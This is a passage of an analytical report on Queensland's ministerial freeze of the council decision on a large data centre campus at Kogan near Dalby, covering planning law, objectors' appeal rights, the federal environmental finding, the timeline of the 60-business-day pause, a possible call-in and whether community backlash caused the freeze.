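Queensland councils base rates on the value of the land, excluding buildings, so a A$14.5 billion campus on a former feedlot would not automatically pay much more in rates than the feedlot did. The council could create a separate, higher rate for data centres, as councils in mining districts do for mines.

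Under planning law, the council can attach conditions that deal with the effects of the development, such as road repairs, noise limits and the opening date of the village, but it can't demand money for good causes. A fund or a local hiring target would have to come from a voluntary agreement, which the council will have much more leverage to negotiate before it approves the campus than afterwards.

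## How the state came to freeze the decision

When the comment period closed on 11 November, the council had 598 submissions to consider and no deadline for its decision. Zerra responded to the submissions within nine days. The federal environment agency cleared the project on 25 November, and two days later Jarrod Bleijie, the deputy premier and planning minister, ordered the council not to decide yet. AAP reported that the order came "after a backlash from the local community". The order did follow the backlash, but it is harder to establish that the backlash caused it.

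### What a submission can do

The council must consider every "properly made" submission, meaning one that arrived on time, in writing, with the writer's name, address and reasons. The number of submissions has no legal weight. If 300 people write that trucks will damage the Dalby-Kogan Road, the council has one point about trucks to consider, though it might examine that point more closely. EconoTimes noted that the objections do not automatically stop the project.

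Anyone who makes a proper submission can also challenge an approval in the state's Planning and Environment Court, according to *Data centre planning approvals in Queensland*, a guide for developers by the law firm Gadens. They don't have to show that the project would harm them personally. The court considers the application afresh, and the developer has to show that the approval should stand. Submitters have 20 business days to appeal, and the developer generally can't act on the approval until that time has passed or the court has dealt with any appeals.

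A single objector could therefore delay construction for many months, possibly more than a year, even if the court sided with Zerra. That would end Anthropic's hope of moving in during 2027. People who only signed the petition have no such right, so the 598 submissions give the opposition more legal power than the petition's 25,000 signatures.

Some of the 598 submissions may not qualify for an appeal. The Queensland Government's *Proposed Call In Notice* for a battery project recorded 173 submissions to the local council, of which 16 were not properly made. At the same rate, about 55 of the 598 would not qualify, leaving more than 500 possible appellants. *State tells council to pause development decision on Western Downs Digital Park* (Howland, 2026) gives a higher count of 627 submissions, of which 625 objected or sought a delay. That total may include late or defective submissions, but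 more than 99% were critical on either count.

### Why Ipswich had no comment period

Queensland has no planning category for data centres. Each council fits them into an existing category, such as industry or "research and technology", and assesses them under its planning scheme's rules for that use in that zone. Gadens reports that large data centres usually go through impact assessment because of their scale and likely effects. Impact assessment requires the applicant to notify the public and allows the council to consider any relevant matter, including ones its planning scheme does not mention.

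The Swanbank proposal in Ipswich went into the other stream, code assessment. In that stream, the council generally has to approve plans that comply with its rules, and nobody else has a right to comment or appeal.

The difference comes from the local planning schemes, not from how many people a project would affect, so people living near a city site can have less say than people living near a feedlot. Ipswich has more than 200,000 residents, and the Western Downs has about 35,000.

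New South Wales has a planning category for data centres, under which any above 15 megawatts can become a state matter. Each of Zerra's buildings would have 24 times that capacity. In Queensland, a regional council began assessing the country's largest data centre campus under rules not written for such buildings. Gadens warns that this gap makes decisions easier to challenge in court, because an opponent can argue that the council applied the wrong criteria. The council had reason to worry about a challenge whether it approved the campus or refused it.

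### Zerra's response to the submissions

Reuters reported on 20 November that Zerra had conceded that many of the submissions raised "reasonable matters". The concession was smaller than it sounds, because a developer can consider a matter reasonable to raise and still think it has already dealt with it. Zerra's own application included reports on traffic and infrastructure, so it could hardly have called those subjects irrelevant.

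Reuters reported no specific changes to the plans. Zerra planned to report "changes demanded by the public", which could mean changes it would make or only changes people had asked for. Neither the filing, as Reuters described it, nor the spokesperson's remarks included a cap on water use, a named power supply or a noise limit.

Zerra could have offered these without restarting the assessment, because Queensland's rules generally let an applicant change a proposal to address a point raised in a submission. A binding promise to use only air cooling, for example, would have been a small concession if the company's water estimate is right. Zerra may still make such an offer, and the freeze gives it more time to do so.

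### What the federal government decided

On 25 November, the federal National Environmental Protection Agency decided that the campus was "not a controlled action", meaning that it did not need environmental approval, although AAP and Howland both described the decision as an approval. Sean calculates that the decision came 58 days after the referral began on 28 September.

The agency ended the process at the first step. An approval would have followed a full assessment, and the government could have attached detailed conditions to it. The agency may have decided quickly because much of the site is a working cattle property beside a power station.

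The finding also has little to do with what most objectors wrote about. National environmental law does not cover electricity prices, housing or traffic, and it protects water resources only from large coal mines and unconventional gas projects such as coal seam gas. A data centre near Dalby would therefore not need federal approval for its effect on groundwater, although a new gas field using the same bores could.

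The decision did matter for timing. It removed the main federal environmental hurdle and left the council's decision as the next big step.

### The direction of 27 November

Bleijie published his direction to the council in a special issue of the Queensland Government Gazette, the state's journal for official notices. Section 95 of the Planning Act 2016 allows the minister to stop a decision on an application already under way, but the minister has to identify a state interest.

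According to AAP, the freeze would let the state further assess the project's economic and environmental impact against the "state interest". In the direction, Bleijie called the campus "a complex and significant project" because of its potential social, economic and environmental impacts, including on electricity supply and water security.

Bleijie had already used most of that language in January 2025, when he paused three wind farm applications for four months under section 95. The Queensland Government Gazette's *Direction to Chief Executive of the Planning Act 2016* (2025) describes the wind farms as "complex and significant projects" because of their potential social, economic and environmental impacts. For the data centre, he added references to electricity supply and water security.

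The direction stops the council from approving or refusing the campus. Bleijie said the government would continue to work with the council on the assessment, so council staff can presumably still study the submissions, question Zerra and draft conditions. If the period ends without further action from the minister, the council can again decide the application.

He could also end the pause early, as he did for the Bungaban wind farm, which lies partly in the Western Downs. Seven weeks into its four-month pause, he ordered a decision within 20 business days. The state's assessment agency then approved it, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The Queensland Government's *Minister's directions and notices* records a similar order in April 2025 for a second wind farm, Wongalee. A pause under section 95 is therefore not evidence that the minister intends to refuse a project, even in an industry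 his government has treated coolly.

### Sixty business days, ending in March

The freeze was almost certainly for 60 business days, as Howland, Radar Digital and Le Monde Informatique's *Australie : le projet de centre de données d'Anthropic suspendu* (2026) all reported. The three may share a source, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. AAP called the freeze a "60-day" pause and a "two-month stay", but a reporter could easily shorten "60 business days" to "60 days" and is unlikely to add "business" by mistake. Planning deadlines in Queensland also normally run in business days.

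The end date depends on how the state counts the summer holidays. The Planning Act leaves out weekends, public holidays and every day from 20 December to 5 January.

| Way of counting from 27 November 2026 | Last day of the freeze |
|---|---|
| 60 calendar days | Tuesday 26 January 2027 |
| 60 business days, leaving out only weekends and public holidays | Thursday 25 February 2027 |
| 60 business days under the Planning Act | Wednesday 10 March 2027 |

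The best estimate for the end of the freeze is 10 March, because 15 business days fall before the Christmas break and 45 after it. The freeze would then last about three and a half months. If the period were counted in calendar days, it would have ended on 26 January.

The delay is serious for Anthropic but not decisive. If the council decides in mid-March, construction could start in late April at the earliest, after the 20 business days allowed for appeals. Zerra would then have about eight months to finish enough of a 360-megawatt building for Anthropic to use before the end of 2027. That would be very fast, but the schedule was already tight before the freeze.

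### How a call-in would differ

According to Howland, the state is considering whether to call in the application. If it did, Bleijie would decide the application. He would still have the submissions, but the people who wrote them would lose their right to appeal to the Planning and Environment Court, because Queensland law does not allow such appeals against a minister's decision on a called-in application. They could still ask a court to review whether the decision was lawful, but that case is narrower and harder to win.

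This makes the freeze a risky gain for the objectors. If it leads to a call-in, the decision will pass from the council, whose ruling they could appeal, to a minister whose government announced the project's main tenant in parliament. But Bleijie has used the power against a developer before. In May 2025 he cancelled the approval of the Moonlight Range wind farm near Rockhampton after calling it in.

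In his January 2025 direction, Bleijie noted that he could call in the wind farms during the pause but not after it. If the same limit applies at Kogan, he has until about 10 March to act. He would have to ask for comments before calling in the project. He allowed 10 business days for comments on a quarry at Reedy Creek, on the Gold Coast. To allow the same time at Kogan, he would have to announce a proposed call-in by late February.

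Calling in the application would probably not produce a quick decision. Bleijie called in two energy projects in the Western Downs, Middle Creek and Marmadua, one March. That July he asked their owner for more information on 19 issues at Middle Creek and 28 at Marmadua, RenewEconomy reported. At a similar pace, the Kogan decision would come well into the second half of 2027.

### From September's welcome to November's pause

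In early September, state minister Dale Last went on Brisbane radio to explain "why the state is ready to host big tech", in the words of 4BC's *QLD secures energy win for data centers despite Canberra pushback* (2026). Two weeks later, the premier announced the Anthropic lease in parliament, calling it a historic agreement. The next day, AAP reported that the state government and the council wanted to go "full steam ahead" while farmers worried. By the end of November, the state government had stopped the council from deciding on the project.

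The government's position changed less than this suggests, because it had been preparing new rules for data centres since at least August. On 26 August the Queensland parliament passed a law that lets ministers speed up "state strategic projects". Gadens had pointed out the day before that nothing in the original bill would stop a data centre from getting this status, which can greatly reduce other people's rights of appeal. The government amended the bill to exclude commercial data centres. *Queensland strategic projects Bill passes, excludes renewables and data centres* (McCredie and Meurling, 2026) quotes Bleijie as saying the exclusion would apply "whilst the government develops the right settings for managing these projects".

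He compared this with renewable energy, where the government already required social impact studies and community benefit agreements for large wind and solar farms. In late 2025 the state extended these requirements to large batteries, which until then could face 77 different sets of council rules, according to pv magazine Australia's *Queensland government empowers communities on battery energy storage systems*.

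The plan for data centres seems to go further. Le Monde Informatique reports that the state wants to take applications away from councils and assess them itself, using criteria that would include public support, effects on the grid and water availability. Both Le Monde Informatique and Radar Digital say the freeze is meant to give the government time to finish this framework.

Those rules could affect Zerra even though it applied before they existed. In Queensland, the decision-maker can give weight to planning rules that took effect after the developer lodged the application. The notice for the battery project describes this situation, in which a council's temporary rules began after the application but before the decision. If the Western Downs council had approved the campus in December, the new framework would have come too late to affect the largest project it was meant to cover.

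In September the government had announced a lease, not a planning approval, and its November statement was still friendly to the industry. Bleijie said Queensland was "open for business" and wanted the investment and jobs data centres can bring. But he also wanted them to stay out of "people's backyards", help lower power prices and protect water. The government had mostly left out these conditions when it celebrated the lease in September, so its tone had changed even if its policy was the same.

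### Why everyone welcomed the pause

Bleijie, the mayor, the main community group and the two companies all backed the freeze, although they want different things from it.

The freeze gave Western Downs Says Pause the delay it had asked for. But Angela Prenzler had complained that no specific law existed to prevent or reduce the effects of the campus. The freeze ends in March, and it will satisfy her only if the state finishes its rules by then or extends the pause. The federal law may well take longer.

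Andrew Smith, the mayor, said people in the district deserved confidence that "the right questions have been asked" before a decision. He had called the promised jobs "massive" in September, and supporting a pause does not contradict that. The pause suits the council, which would otherwise have to judge how 1.44 GW of computers would affect the state's power grid. Council staff would normally rely on Powerlink and state agencies for that, and basic facts about the power supply are still unsettled. Howland reports that Zerra has not ruled out generating electricity from gas on the site. The pause also means Smith does not have to disappoint either the developer or hundreds of objectors before Christmas.

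In their joint statement, Zerra and Anthropic said they were confident of continuing to work with the state and the council, and called the Western Downs one of the best places in Australia to build AI infrastructure. Companies rarely criticise a government whose permission they need, so their positive tone is weak evidence that they wanted the delay, but they could benefit from it. Clear state rules would make an approval easier to defend in court, and a call-in would remove the risk of an appeal by any of several hundred people. A freeze of three and a half months could suit a tenant in a hurry better than a year-long court case.

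### Did the backlash cause the freeze?

AAP wrote in a caption in its December report that "community concern has prompted the review". Le Monde Informatique lists residents' opposition as one cause, alongside energy, water and the lack of suitable rules. The order of events gives some support to both accounts.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 August | The council receives the application |
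| 26 August | Bleijie says the state is developing settings for data centres |
| 16 September | The premier announces Anthropic's lease |
| 11 November | The comment period closes |
| 20 November | Reuters reports that 595 of 598 submissions object or ask for delay |
| 25 November | The federal agency finds that the project needs no federal assessment |
| 27 November | Bleijie orders the freeze |

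The timing of the freeze fits two explanations equally well. It came a week after the Reuters report, which newspapers overseas had picked up, so the minister would have known about the report and may have been responding to the publicity. It also came two days after the federal decision. With the federal check complete and the comment period over, the council could have voted on the application within weeks. A minister who wanted state rules in place first would have had to act at about this time, however many objections the council had received.

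The overlap between the objections and Bleijie's reasons is not strong evidence either. AAP's account of the direction covers water, power and scale, which are three of the submissions' main subjects, but a state engineer would also raise these first about a campus this large. The account does not name noise or road damage, which are more specific to people near Kogan. That omission proves little, because both are hard to present as matters important to the whole state.

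Bleijie's earlier use of the same power shows that he did not need a large number of submissions to pause a project. The three wind farms went through code assessment, so there had been no formal comment period. He gave this as one of his reasons, along with the projects' size and the need to reconsider how the state assessed them. Public opinion may also have influenced the decision, since his government knew that many country people disliked wind farms. Officially, though, a project's size and rules the government considered inadequate were enough to justify a pause.

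His August speech is the best evidence that the submissions were not the original cause. When he told parliament that the government was working on settings for data centres, the council had received at most five objections to the Western Downs Digital Park, the petition was only getting started, and Anthropic's name was not yet public. Opposition to data centres elsewhere in Australia could have encouraged the government to write rules, but the submissions sent to the Western Downs council in October and November came too late to do so.

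They may still have affected what he did with this application. The state had known about the project since August but did not intervene for more than three months. It could have finished its framework while the council continued its assessment, or let the council decide under the existing rules. Business groups would have preferred less interference. The Queenslander's *Don't scare off data centre investment* (2026) reports that in October the Business Council of Australia argued that developers already engaged effectively with local communities. After the submissions, letting a council approve the campus under rules the government itself thought incomplete would have looked much worse.

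Electoral interests point the same way, but only weakly. The next state election is due in October 2028, and the country seats around Dalby have long been safe for the governing Liberal National Party. The government has more to fear from voters across Queensland who blame data centres for their power bills, which may be why Bleijie spoke about lowering prices. The 25,000 signatures from unknown addresses could give the government a more useful warning about those voters than 200 submissions from the surrounding region.

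AAP's account does not list public opposition, the submissions or the petition among the reasons for the direction. Neither do the parts of Bleijie's statement that AAP quoted, unless "not in people's backyards" loosely refers to them. He has been more open about public opposition in other cases. When he proposed to call in the Reedy Creek quarry, the Queensland Government's press release *Crisafulli Government to issue proposed call-in notice for Reedy Creek Quarry* (2026) said the decision followed "significant community feedback and concerns". A minister can give political reasons freely in a press release, but a formal direction has to rest on a state interest, so a careful lawyer would leave a protest out of it even if the protest had been the real reason.

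The government most likely froze the decision because it wanted its own rules in place before anyone approved a campus this large. The objections probably made it easier to stop the council and riskier to let it proceed. The project's scale and the lack of rules could have led to a freeze without the backlash. The backlash alone seems less likely to have caused one if the state had already had a data centre framework it trusted, because the council could then have dealt with the objections in the ordinary way.

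Bleijie will have to give a fuller explanation. Under section 97 of the Planning Act, a minister who issues a direction must report to parliament within 14 sitting days on its nature and the matters he considered. Bleijie did this for the wind farms in the Queensland Government's *Report to the Legislative Assembly*. If he considered the submissions, the report on the Digital Park should mention them. Parliament usually sits three days a week, with a long summer break, so he may not have to table the report until after the freeze has ended.
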